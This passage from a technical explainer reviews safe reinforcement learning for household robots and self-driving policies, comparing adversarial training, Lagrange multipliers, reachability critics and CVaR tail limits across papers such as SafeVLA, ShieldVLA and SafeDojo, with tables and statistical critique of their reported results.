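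Two of the six algorithms also use a Lagrange multiplier on safety cost, so the experiments allow a rough comparison of the two meanings of "max". The table gives crash rates averaged over the five test conditions.

| Algorithm | Recorded traffic | ADV-0 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 35.4% | 24.8% |
| PPO with multiplier | 32.3% | 23.6% |
| SAC | 31.6% | 22.5% |
| SAC with multiplier | 30.7% | 23.9% |

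SAC, or soft actor-critic, is another standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Adding the attacker lowered the crash rate by 7 to 11 percentage points. Adding the multiplier lowered it by 3 points at most and raised it slightly in one case, and most of these smaller differences are within the variation between runs. The results show that engineers can use both at once, and that a multiplier can't replace practice in difficult scenes. They don't show that attackers are generally more useful than multipliers, because the reward already penalised crashes heavily, which left less for the multiplier to add, and four of the five tests involved attackers.

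### When the attacker is too strong or too narrow

An adversary with no restrictions can make the task impossible, and the robot then learns either excessive caution or nothing. In a household task, for example, the adversary could balance a glass on the robot's own arm, which no policy can learn to handle. If every approach to the table ends in broken glass, the best policy is to stay away from the table.

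The attacker may also settle on one kind of attack, in which case the policy learns to resist that kind but remains weak against others. *Keep on Going* (2025), a paper on robust humanoid locomotion, identifies a related problem in zero-sum games, where the attacker may stop improving and the policy then overfits to a weak opponent. The paper therefore drops the zero-sum rule and rewards the attacker directly for causing safety failures, as well as for making the robot do worse.

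Even without these problems, it is hard to reach the ideal solution, an equilibrium in which neither policy can do better by changing alone. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) notes that finding this equilibrium can be prohibitively difficult with deep networks. ADV-0 has a proof of convergence, but the proof assumes that each side solves its own problem exactly and that the driver's objective includes the KL term, which the actual training omits. In practice, none of five longer runs of two million steps broke down.

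Another obstacle is that most physical simulators don't supply gradients, so the attacker can't calculate how a small change in its path would affect the driver's return. Pinto and colleagues got around this in 2017 by training the adversary with reinforcement learning, which needs only rewards. ADV-0 reports that such an adversary failed to learn complete vehicle paths in realistic traffic in preliminary experiments, so it ranks proposed paths instead. It doesn't include the 2017 method in its comparisons, so that method's performance on these scenes is unknown.

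ADV-0's plausibility limit, the KL term, addresses several of these problems. A path with zero probability in the traffic model keeps zero probability however much damage it would do. Rare paths stay fairly rare unless they are very damaging. In the earlier example, suppose the scenario with a return of 2 is a hundred times less common than each of the others. At a temperature of 4, its weight falls from 0.67 to 0.02, and the scenario with a return of 6 gets most of the weight. At a temperature of 1, the rare scenario still gets a weight of 0.35. The driver therefore trains on a mixture of difficult but mostly survivable situations, which also counteracts collapse and excessive caution.

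The limit didn't make the attacks fully natural. ADV-0's attacks received a penalty of 11.4 for unrealistic movement, compared with 9.8 for random samples from the traffic model and 12.0 for attacks chosen only to cause collisions.

The limit also supports a guarantee about real traffic:

$$J_{\text{real}} \;\ge\; J_{\text{attack}} - \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma\, V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\, \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(G_\psi \,\Vert\, G_0)},$$

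where $J_{\text{real}}$ and $J_{\text{attack}}$ are the driver's expected returns in real traffic and under attack, and $V_{\max}$ is the highest possible return. A driver that does well against an attacker close to normal traffic should also do reasonably well in normal traffic. But with the discount factor of 0.99 used in the experiments, even a divergence of 0.01 makes the subtracted term 14 times the highest possible return. The bound explains why it makes sense to keep the attacker close to real traffic, but it gives no usable safety figure.

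The guaranteed limit assumes that the traffic model matches real roads. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* acknowledges that the guarantee covers rare but plausible events, not those the model rules out. If the recordings never include a mattress falling off a lorry, the attacker won't generate one. A kitchen version would need a similar model of where people leave pans, knives and glasses, and the robot's training would miss any arrangement that the model left out. It would also have to work with camera images, whereas ADV-0's driving policies receive distances and speeds as numbers. ADV-0's developers expect the extension to images to be difficult.

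### Worst-case noise for robot arms

For robots that handle objects, the closest work so far deals mainly with disturbances to the robot's observations and actions. Two unrelated groups published methods called RobustVLA in 2025, and only one of the methods searches for a worst case.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, first tested existing VLAs under 17 perturbations:

- Five affect the robot's actions, such as random noise and sudden spikes.
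- Six affect its camera images, such as blur and dead pixels.
- Three affect the surroundings: external forces, irrelevant objects and changed lighting.
- Three affect the wording of the instruction.

The models were most vulnerable to disturbances in their actions. Action noise equal to 2.5% of the maximum range cut the success rate of the model $\pi_0$ to 52.4%, and noise of 5% made it fail completely. Protection against one kind of disturbance didn't carry over to others. BYOVLA, which edits distracting details out of camera images, improved success under image disturbances by an average of 4 percentage points but did not improve it under the other kinds.

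Their training method looks for the action noise $\delta$, within a fixed size $\epsilon$, that makes the imitation loss as high as possible. It then trains the policy on both the original and the disturbed actions:

$$\min_\theta \Big[\, \mathcal{L}(\theta) + w \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(\theta;\, a + \delta) \Big],$$

where $a$ is the recorded action and $w$ sets the weight of the disturbed examples. The loss comes from recorded demonstrations and has a gradient, so the search needs no simulator. It proceeds in small steps uphill and may miss the true maximum. It also finds the noise that is worst for the loss, which isn't necessarily the noise most likely to cause an accident. Guo and colleagues defend the substitution with a pilot study in which higher loss went closely with lower success (a correlation of −0.95).

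The method trains the policy to produce the same actions for disturbed images and instructions as for the originals. It treats the choice of which kind of disturbance to train on as a bandit problem, favouring those that have done the most harm so far, with a bonus for those it has seldom tried. This selection process resembles an adaptive adversary limited to a fixed list of disturbances.

On the simulated LIBERO tasks, the method raised average success under the 17 perturbations by 12.6 percentage points for $\pi_0$ and 10.4 for OpenVLA. On a real robot arm with four types of disturbance, its success rate was 65.6 points higher than $\pi_0$'s when both learned from 25 demonstrations, and 30 points higher with 100.

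The other method, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, comes from Westlake University and covers noise in observations and actions. Instead of solving for the worst noise, it derives a limit on how much return noise can cost. The limit is proportional to

$$H L_r L_f^{H} \Big( \epsilon_0 + \sum_i \delta_i + \lambda_s \epsilon_s + \sigma \sqrt{d} \Big).$$

The terms in brackets are the policy's initial error $\epsilon_0$, the changes $\delta_i$ in the policy between updates, its sensitivity $\lambda_s$ to observations times the size $\epsilon_s$ of the observation noise, and the action noise $\sigma$ scaled by the number of action dimensions $d$. Training can influence the second and third terms, so the method adds two penalties to ordinary reinforcement learning, one on how much the policy's actions change between updates and one on how sharply its action probabilities respond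 to small changes in the observation.

The factor in front depends on the episode length $H$ and on how strongly the reward ($L_r$) and the robot's surroundings ($L_f$) respond to small changes. If a small error grows by 5% per step, $L_f^H$ is about 130 after 100 steps. Like ADV-0's guarantee, the formula is more useful for choosing what to penalise than for predicting performance. The Westlake researchers report that their method was more robust than earlier ones across a range of robot tasks.

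In *STRONG-VLA*, Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026) question whether a policy should learn from clean and disturbed inputs at the same time, as it does in Guo and colleagues' method. The policy learns to use fine detail in clean images but to ignore it in disturbed ones, so the two kinds of training conflict. Their alternative uses no adversary and trains the policy first on increasingly severe disturbances, then on clean data alone. For $\pi_0$, success rose by up to 16.5% under the kinds of disturbance used in training, but only by up to 5.6% under new kinds.

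All three methods target disturbances to inputs and actions much more than physical hazards. Their main measure is the success rate, which doesn't count anything the robot breaks along the way. A steadier arm will probably knock over fewer glasses, but a policy can resist every kind of noise and still reliably take a short path past a hot pan. Training against such hazards would require an attacker that moves the pan or the glass, as RedVLA's search does, and a penalty when the robot touches them.

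## What safety costs in task performance

In the cup errand, the safer route around the stove succeeds 80% of the time, while squeezing past the pan succeeds 90% of the time. In SafeVLA's results, by contrast, the safer policy completed slightly more tasks than the one trained on reward alone. But a stricter cost limit seems to reduce success, and these success rates include errands on which something broke.

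### SafeVLA's main results

Each cell in the table gives the success rate, then the average cumulative cost. FLaRe, like SafeVLA, starts from SPOC.

| Policy | Find an object | Pick up | Fetch |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC (imitation only) | 0.430 / 13.504 | 0.860 / 10.288 | 0.140 / 13.970 |
| FLaRe (task reward only) | 0.822 / 12.356 | 0.912 / 7.076 | 0.605 / 43.364 |
| FLaRe with a fixed penalty | 0.750 / 4.755 | 0.918 / 7.496 | 0.450 / 18.190 |
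| SafeVLA | 0.865 / 1.854 | 0.928 / 0.372 | 0.637 / 8.084 |

Zhang and colleagues report that SafeVLA reduces cost by 83.58% and raises success by 3.85% compared with FLaRe. The first figure is based on total cost across the three tasks, which is 10.31 for SafeVLA and 62.80 for FLaRe. Fetching accounts for two thirds of the difference, so the 83.58% mostly reflects that task. The reductions for the three tasks (85.0%, 94.7% and 81.4%) average 87.0%.

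The 3.85% gain in success is relative. The average success rates, rounded to two decimals, are 0.81 and 0.78, a difference of about 3 percentage points. The tests covered 200 houses for finding an object, 171 for picking one up and 172 for fetching one, and SafeVLA succeeded in roughly 9, 3 and 6 more episodes, respectively. Differences of that size could easily be chance. The results are better evidence that success did not measurably fall than that it improved.

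SafeVLA's fetch cost also appears as 8.984, in the table of results under changed lighting and colours. The higher figure may be right, because an early version of the paper splits the cost into 7.93 for risks to the robot and 1.054 for risks to objects, which add up to 8.984. The overall reduction would then be 82.1%, which is almost unchanged, but SafeVLA would have slightly exceeded the cost limit of 8.67 for fetching.

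The size of the reduction also depends on the baseline. Reward training made FLaRe four times as successful as SPOC at fetching but also tripled the cost, perhaps because a robot that gets further into the task has more chances to hit something. SafeVLA's total cost was 73% lower than SPOC's.

Zhang and colleagues also applied their training to four other robot models and, as with SPOC, found no large loss in task success. On ProcTHOR and RoboTHOR, two benchmarks of simulated homes, the safety cost fell by 3.5 to 13.2 per episode, while changes in the success rate ranged from −2.1 to +5.7 percentage points.

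### Why fewer collisions can mean more successes

Collisions often hinder the task as well as damaging furniture, so learning to avoid them is, up to a point, part of learning the task. A robot wedged between the fridge and the wall can't get any closer to the cup, and a robot that knocks the cup off the table can no longer pick it up.

FLaRe's test episodes fit this explanation. Cumulative cost and success had a correlation of −0.39, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Fan and colleagues found a similar pattern in other robot policies, where 58% of failed episodes broke a safety rule, compared with 22% of successful ones.

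These figures don't show whether collisions cause failures or the reverse. A robot that can't find the cup keeps driving for up to 600 steps, so it has more time to hit things. A cluttered house can also cause both.

*SafeDojo* (2026) trains a robot arm to move objects past an obstacle. To avoid real collisions, the policy practises inside a video model that predicts what the camera would see after each action. One network scores the predicted images for task success, another estimates the probability of touching the obstacle, and a Lagrange multiplier sets the balance between them. On one task, the full method had a success rate of 60% and a safe success rate of 48%. Without the safety constraint, these fell to 40% and 34%. *SafeDojo* explains that shortcuts through the obstacle can block the arm, loosen its grip or push the target out of place. The percentages are all multiples of 2, which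 suggests only 50 episodes per setting, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

Zhang and colleagues also claim that SafeVLA's safety is largely decoupled from task success, so that the robot stays safe even when it fails. Their evidence is a weaker correlation between cost and success, of −0.18. If the two were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would appear by chance 1.36% of the time (p = 0.0136). They treat the correlation as not significant because they use a threshold of 1%, but it would be significant at the more common threshold of 5%.

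Missing the 1% significance threshold doesn't show that SafeVLA's true correlation between cost and success is zero. With about 200 episodes, the data are compatible with any value from −0.31 to −0.04. The correlation is probably weaker in SafeVLA than in FLaRe, but the difference has a p-value of about 0.02, so it would miss the 1% threshold too.

### Where the trade-off appears

Zhang and colleagues trained SafeVLA to find objects under three cost limits, each a share of the cost at which FLaRe settled in training.

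| Share of FLaRe's cost | Cost limit | Measured cost | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.80 | 5.91 | 0.87 |
| 20% | 2.32 | 1.85 | 0.86 |
| 10% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 0.82 |

Tightening the limit from 50% to 20% removed four violations per episode and reduced success by about 1 point. Tightening it again to 10% removed only 0.7 more per episode and reduced success by about 4 points. The robot could apparently avoid the violations removed by the first tightening with almost no effect on task success.

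In theory, the best multiplier measures this exchange rate. If $J_r^\star(b)$ is the best return that any policy can achieve under the limit $b$, then

$$\lambda^\star = \frac{\partial J_r^\star(b)}{\partial b},$$

wherever this slope exists. In the cup errand, raising the limit from 0.1 to 0.5 raises the best success rate from 0.8 to 0.9, so each unit of extra cost is worth 0.25, which is also the best multiplier. The same calculation for SafeVLA, with success in place of return, gives roughly 0.002 per unit between the two looser limits and 0.06 between the two stricter ones.

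The curve has the expected shape, but the evidence for it is weak because the differences in success are only about 2 and 8 episodes out of 200. Even under the strictest limit, SafeVLA matched FLaRe's success rate of 0.822. All three limits apply to the average cost, and limiting the cost of the worst episodes can reduce return far more.

The fixed penalty lowered task success more clearly. Compared with FLaRe, it reduced success by 7 points on finding an object and 15 points on fetching one, and it didn't reduce the cost at all on picking one up. Zhang and colleagues also tried penalty weights of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, but none that met the 2.32 limit matched SafeVLA's success rate.

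This comparison favours the adaptive multiplier, but the four weights were spaced a factor of ten apart, so some untested weight might have done nearly as well. The experiment does show that the multiplier can find a good weight in a single training run.

*SafeDojo* contains a similar comparison on its single test task. Fixing the multiplier at its starting value of 0.3 gave a success rate of 68% and a safe success rate of 46%, compared with 60% and 48% when the multiplier could adapt. If the test had 50 episodes, the fixed version completed four more tasks but one fewer safely. The researchers then varied the starting value of the adaptive multiplier:

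| Starting multiplier | Success | Safe success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 38% |
| 0.2 | 74% | 58% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 48% |
| 0.6 | 36% | 26% |

Task success fell when the weight on safety was either too low or too high. The starting value of the multiplier that sets this weight mattered so much partly because training lasted only 20 to 100 policy updates, compared with thousands for SafeVLA, so the multiplier had little time to adjust.

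The researchers also used SafeVLA's method to train their own robot arm, which provides an outside check on the method. The next table covers 16 simulated tasks with an obstacle near the target. PPO is reinforcement learning on task reward alone, and AEGIS is the run-time filter from *VLSA*.

| Method | Success | Safe success | Successes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 52.1% | 39.0% | 25% |
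| PPO | 54.1% | 39.9% | 26% |
| SafeVLA's method | 54.3% | 45.0% | 17% |
| AEGIS | 32.4% | 28.5% | 12% |
| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 53.3% | 17% |

On average, SafeVLA's method again did not reduce success compared with PPO, and it raised safe success by 5 points. But on the longest tasks, in which the robot has to place two objects in turn, success fell from 49% to 38%, and safe success barely changed. This may be because long tasks give the robot more opportunities to lose time through caution, although SafeVLA did not test that explanation.

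The AEGIS filter reduced task success the most, by 20 points compared with imitation alone. Fewer of its successes involved a collision, but it prevented so many successes that safe success also fell, by 10 points. These figures come from SafeDojo's own test of this rival method, and a better-tuned filter might do better.

In further tests on real robot arms, with 50 trials per method, PPO completed 18 tasks, 7 of them without touching the obstacle. SafeVLA's method completed 20, 18 of them safely, and SafeDojo completed 38, 35 of them safely. In this small sample, SafeVLA's multiplier greatly improved safety over PPO but barely changed the success rate.

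### ShieldVLA: switching between reward and recovery

*ShieldVLA*, from September 2026, attributes the trade-off to how training applies the penalty. The paper argues that a global penalty on cost works against the reward throughout training and makes the robot cautious even where there is no danger.

This is only partly true of SafeVLA. In an empty hallway, where every movement has the same expected future cost, the cost advantage is zero and the penalty doesn't favour any action over another. But when one of two acceptable routes is slightly riskier, the penalty affects which one the robot chooses. Errors in the cost critic can also make safe actions look risky. SafeVLA divides its loss by $1+\lambda$, so a large multiplier $\lambda$ weakens the reward signal everywhere.

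ShieldVLA instead considers the worst future moment. It gives every state $s$ a safety margin $\ell(s)$, which is positive if the state is safe and negative if a violation is under way. Leaving out discounting, the value of a state is the worst margin the robot would meet if it acted as safely as possible from then on:

$$V(s) = \max_{\pi}\, \min_{t \ge 0}\, \ell(s_t), \qquad s_0 = s.$$

If this value is negative, a violation is inevitable; otherwise, the robot can still avoid every violation. Control engineers call this approach Hamilton–Jacobi reachability.

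Suppose the margins are 0.6, 0.1, −0.5 and 0.6 when the robot squeezes past the pan, and 0.6, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6 when it goes around the stove. The worst margins are −0.5 and 0.3. If these are the only two routes, the kitchen door has a value of 0.3 and counts as safe.

A critic learns the corresponding value for each state and action from the rule

$$Q(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s) + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(s),\; \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big]\Big\},$$

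where $s'$ is the next state. An ordinary critic adds the present reward to the value of what follows. This critic takes the smaller of the present margin and the value of what follows, so one bad moment lowers the value of the steps that lead to it, and later safe steps can't make up for it. The method therefore concentrates on the worst moment of an episode, whereas an adversary such as ADV-0 concentrates on the worst scene.

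If the critic's $Q$ for the policy's planned action is above a small threshold (0.05 in the household tasks), training on that step uses only the task reward. Otherwise, training ignores the reward and pushes the policy towards actions with a higher $Q$. A weight much like a Lagrange multiplier sets the strength of this push, but it has no effect on steps where $Q$ is above the threshold.

$Q$ assumes the best possible later actions, so a robot at the kitchen door that turns towards the stove still counts as safe because it could turn back. Training switches to recovery only when the planned movement leaves too little room to continue safely. This avoids needless caution, but it also leaves a smaller margin for errors by the critic, which learns from noisy image scores.

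The researchers retrained SafeVLA for comparison. The table lists the safe success rate, as the paper defines it, and then the average cost. VisionCBF is a run-time filter that works from camera images.

| Method | Navigation | Fetch |
|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 0.45 / 13.2 | 0.15 / 14.1 |
| VisionCBF | 0.24 / 1.22 | 0.18 / 6.34 |
| SafeVLA | 0.59 / 1.82 | 0.34 / 8.98 |
| ShieldVLA | 0.68 / 1.44 | 0.49 / 5.50 |

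ShieldVLA did better than SafeVLA on both measures and both tasks. Its success rate varied by only 0.03 to 0.04 across three training runs, but the comparison has just one figure for SafeVLA. VisionCBF had the lowest cost on navigation, but its success rate was about half that of the policy with no safety mechanism.

*ShieldVLA* reports an average cost reduction of 57% compared with SafeVLA across five environments, but the costs in its main results table give an average reduction of 47%. The difference comes from the simplest task, steering a simulated car, for which the paper's text gives a cost of zero and the table gives 1.3. On the two household tasks, the reductions are 21% and 39%.

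To test the switching itself, the researchers had a small wheeled robot drive to a coloured ball without getting too close to a single obstacle. They compared switching with a penalty from the same critic, applied at every step with an adaptive weight. Switching had a success rate of 0.54 and a cost of 6.90, compared with 0.33 and 7.80 for the penalty. SafeVLA had a success rate of 0.34 and a cost of 14.6 on this task. The new critic therefore seems to account for most of the reduction in cost, and the switching for most of the gain in success.

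That is good evidence for the objection, but it comes from one simple environment and depends on the safety signal. When a plain collision signal replaced the graded image scores, switching still had a higher success rate than SafeVLA on both household tasks, but its success rate on the wheeled robot fell to 0.31.

### Successes that include violations

SafeVLA's success rate on finding an object is 0.865 in its own paper, which counts every completed task, and 0.59 in *ShieldVLA*, which defines success as completing the task with no violations. If the SafeVLA policies tested in the two papers completed tasks at the same rate, about 32% of those completed tasks would include at least one violation. For fetching, with rates of 0.637 and 0.34, the share would be 47%.

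One reason to doubt this comparison is that the two figures come from separate training runs. Another is that they may measure success differently. An appendix to *ShieldVLA* describes success for the simulated car as the share of episodes that reach the goal. The policy with no safety mechanism also scored 0.45 and 0.15, very close to SPOC's ordinary success rates of 0.43 and 0.14, so these scores may count every completed task. If the 0.59 does too, the new training run produced a much less capable policy than the original.

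The robot-arm results in *SafeDojo* avoid this problem because they give both measures for the same policy. With SafeVLA's method, 17% of successes involved a collision, compared with 26% for PPO. The share in SafeVLA's own houses is unknown but unlikely to be close to zero, because the average fetch episode had about eight violations and 64% of episodes ended in success.

Fan and colleagues measured how common such successes are among 24 robot policies. Most of the policies were trained by imitation, and none were trained on the safety rules used in the evaluation. Their benchmark, SafeVLA-Bench, leaves existing simulated tasks unchanged and checks each recorded episode for eight kinds of violation, such as using excessive contact force, tilting a cup or moving an object that isn't part of the task. It skips rules that conflict with the task, so a robot may tilt a bottle to put it in a wine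 rack.

Fifteen policies had success rates above 90% on tabletop tasks, yet 18% to 28% of their episodes included a violation. In simulated kitchens, 38% to 56% of each policy's successes included a violation. The same problem appeared in a small trial with a real arm, where the object slipped or fell in 4 of 26 successes but still ended up in the box.

More capable policies were not much safer. Among five kitchen policies tested from the same starting conditions, success ranged from 43% to 82%, but the share of episodes without a violation stayed between 49% and 52%. Safe success rose from 23% for the least successful policy to 44% for the most successful. But nearly half of every policy's successes were unsafe, so a household with the best robot would see more errands completed, including more in which the robot knocked or dropped something.

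Some of these violations are minor, since moving a bystander object by more than 5 mm counts as one. On one kitchen task, every successful run by every policy broke a rule. Fan and colleagues point out that in such cases the task or the rule may be at fault instead of the policy.

They also used the benchmark to make a policy safer. They ran the model $\pi_{0.5}$ 1,600 times on ten tabletop tasks and looked for pairs of successful episodes that began with the same arrangement but in which only one was safe. They then used 607 of these pairs to train the model to prefer the safe episode, with a form of direct preference optimisation, the method ADV-0 uses for its attacker. Both episodes in a pair complete the task, so the training never ranks a failed episode above a successful one.

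Averaged over three training runs, the preference method raised the share of safe episodes from 85.0% to 90.8%, while success fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. Training the model to imitate its safe successes helped less, raising the share of safe episodes to between 86% and 88%. The preference method has no cost limit, and it can learn only from situations that the policy already handles safely some of the time. On one task, three starting arrangements produced unsafe successes but no safe ones, so they supplied no training pairs.

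## Rare and extreme failures

SafeVLA makes rare failures common in training so that the safety penalty can remove them. If one home in 10,000 has a knife on the edge of the kitchen table, a policy that trains in typical homes will encounter one only two or three times in 25,000 episodes. If one training home in 100 has such a knife, the policy encounters one about 250 times. The penalty for each knife that falls is the same however rare falls are, so the policy learns from falls in proportion to how often they happen.

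As evidence that this works, Zhang and colleagues offer the spread of costs across their test episodes and the costs on tasks that the robot cannot complete.

### The worst episodes in SafeVLA's tests

No SafeVLA episode in the test houses had a cumulative cost above 10, and the highest cost was 1/35 of the highest under FLaRe, which was trained only on reward. If SafeVLA's highest cost was close to 10, FLaRe's was close to 350. An episode lasts at most 600 steps, so a cost near 350 means the robot kept colliding for much of the episode.

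Zhang and colleagues describe this as the distribution across all test trajectories, but it can hardly cover all three tasks. SafeVLA's average cost on fetching is about 8. If no fetch episode cost more than 10, at most a fifth of them could be free of violations, and most of the others would have to be close to 10. When the researchers changed the colours of walls and floors, the average on fetching rose to 15.3, so some episodes in those tests must have cost more than 10. The same analysis's correlations between cost and success also point to a single task, because their p-values fit a sample of about 190 episodes. That is far fewer than the 543 scenes in total but more than the 171 for picking up or the 172 for fetching, which leaves the 200 for finding an object. The result therefore most likely applies only to that task, where the average cost was 1.85.

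A test of 200 episodes also leaves room for failures that happened not to occur. If a share $p$ of all episodes would cost more than 10, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent episodes is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

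Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 200 episodes it gives an upper bound of 1.5%, since the chance of seeing no extreme episodes at that rate is $0.985^{200}$, or about 0.05. At a rate of 1.5%, a robot that runs ten errands a day would have an extreme episode about once a week. For the two smaller test sets, the bound would be about 1.7% if no episode had an extreme cost. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, the researchers would need 30,000 episodes without an extreme cost. Their training runs were about that long, so a simulated test of this size is feasible.

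The ratio of 1/35 is even less reliable, because it compares only one episode from each policy. Another 200 houses could change it a lot.

Every violation adds 1 to the cost however serious it is, so a high cumulative cost reflects repetition more than severity. An episode in which a knife falls and nothing else goes wrong has a low cost and ranks among the safer ones. The absence of costs above 10 shows that SafeVLA's robot rarely, if ever, gets stuck and keeps pushing. Single serious accidents may still happen, since the earlier breakdown by hazard includes about 11 violations involving unstable objects in 200 episodes.

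### Tasks that cannot be completed

For the other test, Zhang and colleagues built scenes with new goals and unfamiliar instructions. Every policy failed nearly every time. The table compares the average costs in these scenes with those in ordinary object-finding.

| Policy | Finding an object | Impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SPOC (imitation only) | 13.50 | 14.63 |
| FLaRe (task reward only) | 12.36 | 71.68 |
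| SafeVLA | 1.85 | 2.20 |

FLaRe's safety cost is nearly six times as high when it cannot succeed. Its training rewarded only success, so it kept trying and repeatedly collided with things while making no progress. SafeVLA's robot usually explored cautiously for a while and then often stopped moving. Zhang and colleagues conclude that SafeVLA's policy is safe by default, even when it fails.

Stopping is a good response to a task the robot cannot complete, and most owners would prefer it to repeated collisions with the furniture. But a robot that stands still has no collisions, so part of SafeVLA's low cost reflects inactivity rather than careful movement. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) ran into the same problem in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, where no policy completed even the first stage of a simulated racetrack. Across six training methods, average cost had a correlation of 0.98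 with distance travelled, although two of the methods accounted for most of that pattern. Measuring SafeVLA's cost per metre travelled would help to separate the effect of inactivity from that of careful movement.

The impossible tasks are extreme conditions, but the result is still an average, so a cost of 2.20 could come from about two bumps in every episode or from 22 bumps in every tenth episode and none in the others.

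### Why a limit on the average leaves the tail open

The same ambiguity affects SafeVLA's training, because the multiplier responds only to the average cost. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives an example with a cost limit of 25. Out of 100 episodes, 90 have no cost and 10 have a cost of 100. The average is 10, well within the limit, so the multiplier would fall. Up to 25 of the 100 episodes could have a cost of 100 before the multiplier started to rise.

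A limit on the average cost restricts the tail a little. Costs are never negative, so the worst tenth of episodes can't have a higher total cost than all the episodes together, and their average can be at most ten times the overall average. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) proves a version of this bound that allows for errors in the estimated costs. With SafeVLA's object-finding limit of 2.32, the tenfold bound allows an average of up to 23.2 in the worst tenth.

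The standard measure of the tail is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha} \int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F_C^{-1}(u)\, du.$$

Here $F_C^{-1}(u)$ is the cost at position $u$ when episodes are ordered from lowest to highest cost, so $F_C^{-1}(0.95)$ is the cost that 95% of episodes do not exceed. With 100 test episodes and $\alpha = 0.1$, CVaR is the average of the ten highest costs. In the example above, CVaR is 100.

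CVaR is itself a maximum. It is the highest average cost that anyone could produce by reweighting the episodes, if no episode's weight may grow by more than a factor of $1/\alpha$:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \max_{w}\; \mathbb{E}\big[w(\tau)\, C(\tau)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le w(\tau) \le \frac{1}{\alpha}, \quad \mathbb{E}[w(\tau)] = 1.$$

To see why, start with 100 episodes that each have a weight of 1/100. With $\alpha = 0.1$, each weight can rise to at most 1/10, and the weights must still add up to 1. Moving weight from one episode to a worse one raises the average, so the average is highest when the ten worst episodes have weights of 1/10 each and the others have none. CVaR is therefore the average cost of the ten worst episodes. With $\alpha = 1$, no weight can rise, so CVaR equals the ordinary average. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, CVaR approaches the cost of the single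 worst episode.

Replacing the average cost in SafeVLA's problem with CVaR would therefore add another maximising variable:

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \Big[ -J_r(\theta) + \lambda \Big( \max_w \mathbb{E}\big[w(\tau)\, C(\tau)\big] - b \Big) \Big].$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ still sets how heavily cost is penalised, and the weights $w$ now select the episodes that count. This brings the problem closer to training against an adversary that changes the scenes, but reweighting can only emphasise episodes that occur. It also has limited effect on very rare events. A failure with a cost of 100 that happens once in 1,000 episodes adds 0.1 to the average cost and at most 1 to the CVaR of the worst tenth.

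Tetteh and Fleming call a policy tail-safe if the average cost of its worst tenth of episodes (the CVaR) is within the same limit that applies to the average over all episodes. SafeVLA almost certainly fails this standard on the task of finding an object, where its average cost is 1.85 and the limit is 2.32. Each episode's cost is a whole number of violations, so keeping the worst tenth within 2.32 would require more than 70% of episodes to have exactly two violations, which is unlikely for any real robot. The standard is strict, though, and an engineer could reasonably set a higher limit for the worst tenth than for the average.

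### When training can control the tail

In a study published in October 2026, Tetteh and Fleming measured how large the tail is under standard methods. They used Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated control tasks, with episodes of up to 1,000 steps and a cost limit of 25. In the navigation tasks, a simple robot moves among hazards and incurs a cost for each step on which it breaks a rule. They trained policies with five algorithms that limit average cost, then ran each final policy for 100 new episodes. FOCOPS and the three algorithms with "Lagrangian" in their names adjust a Lagrange multiplier. The fifth, CPO, has no multiplier and applies the cost limit to each policy update.

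| Algorithm | Task | Return | Average cost | Worst tenth | Worst tenth ÷ limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| FOCOPS | PointGoal1 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
| CPO | PointGoal1 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 |
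| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |
| FOCOPS | PointButton1 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointButton1 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |

None of the policies is tail-safe, but eight of the nine rows also exceed the limit on average cost, so they are mainly examples of training that failed to meet its own constraint. Only CPO on PointGoal1 fits the paper's title, with an average cost of 19 and a worst tenth of 139, and it barely did the task. SAC-Lagrangian on PointPush1, from a later experiment, is a clearer case. It had an average cost of 8, a worst tenth of 76 and, again, a return of about zero.

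The natural remedy is a stricter constraint, and Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of them in 38 training runs:

- Feasibility gating trains a critic to predict whether a violation lies ahead. The policy pursues reward where the critic predicts safety and tries to avoid violations elsewhere, much like the switching in *ShieldVLA*.
- Budget as state tells the policy how much of its cost limit remains in the current episode. Once it has used up the limit, a penalty replaces the task reward.
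- A tail-driven multiplier rises and falls with the tail of the ten most recent training episodes instead of the average.
- A quantile critic predicts the whole range of future costs for each action, and the policy receives a penalty based on the worst part of that range.

All four failed in the same way. As the penalty grew, the return fell towards zero, while the CVaR of the worst tenth stayed above about 130 and often rose. None of the 17 policies fully tested on PointGoal1, including one trained without a constraint, was tail-safe. On PointButton1, the two families the researchers tried had almost no return, and the CVaR of their worst tenth was between 200 and 420.

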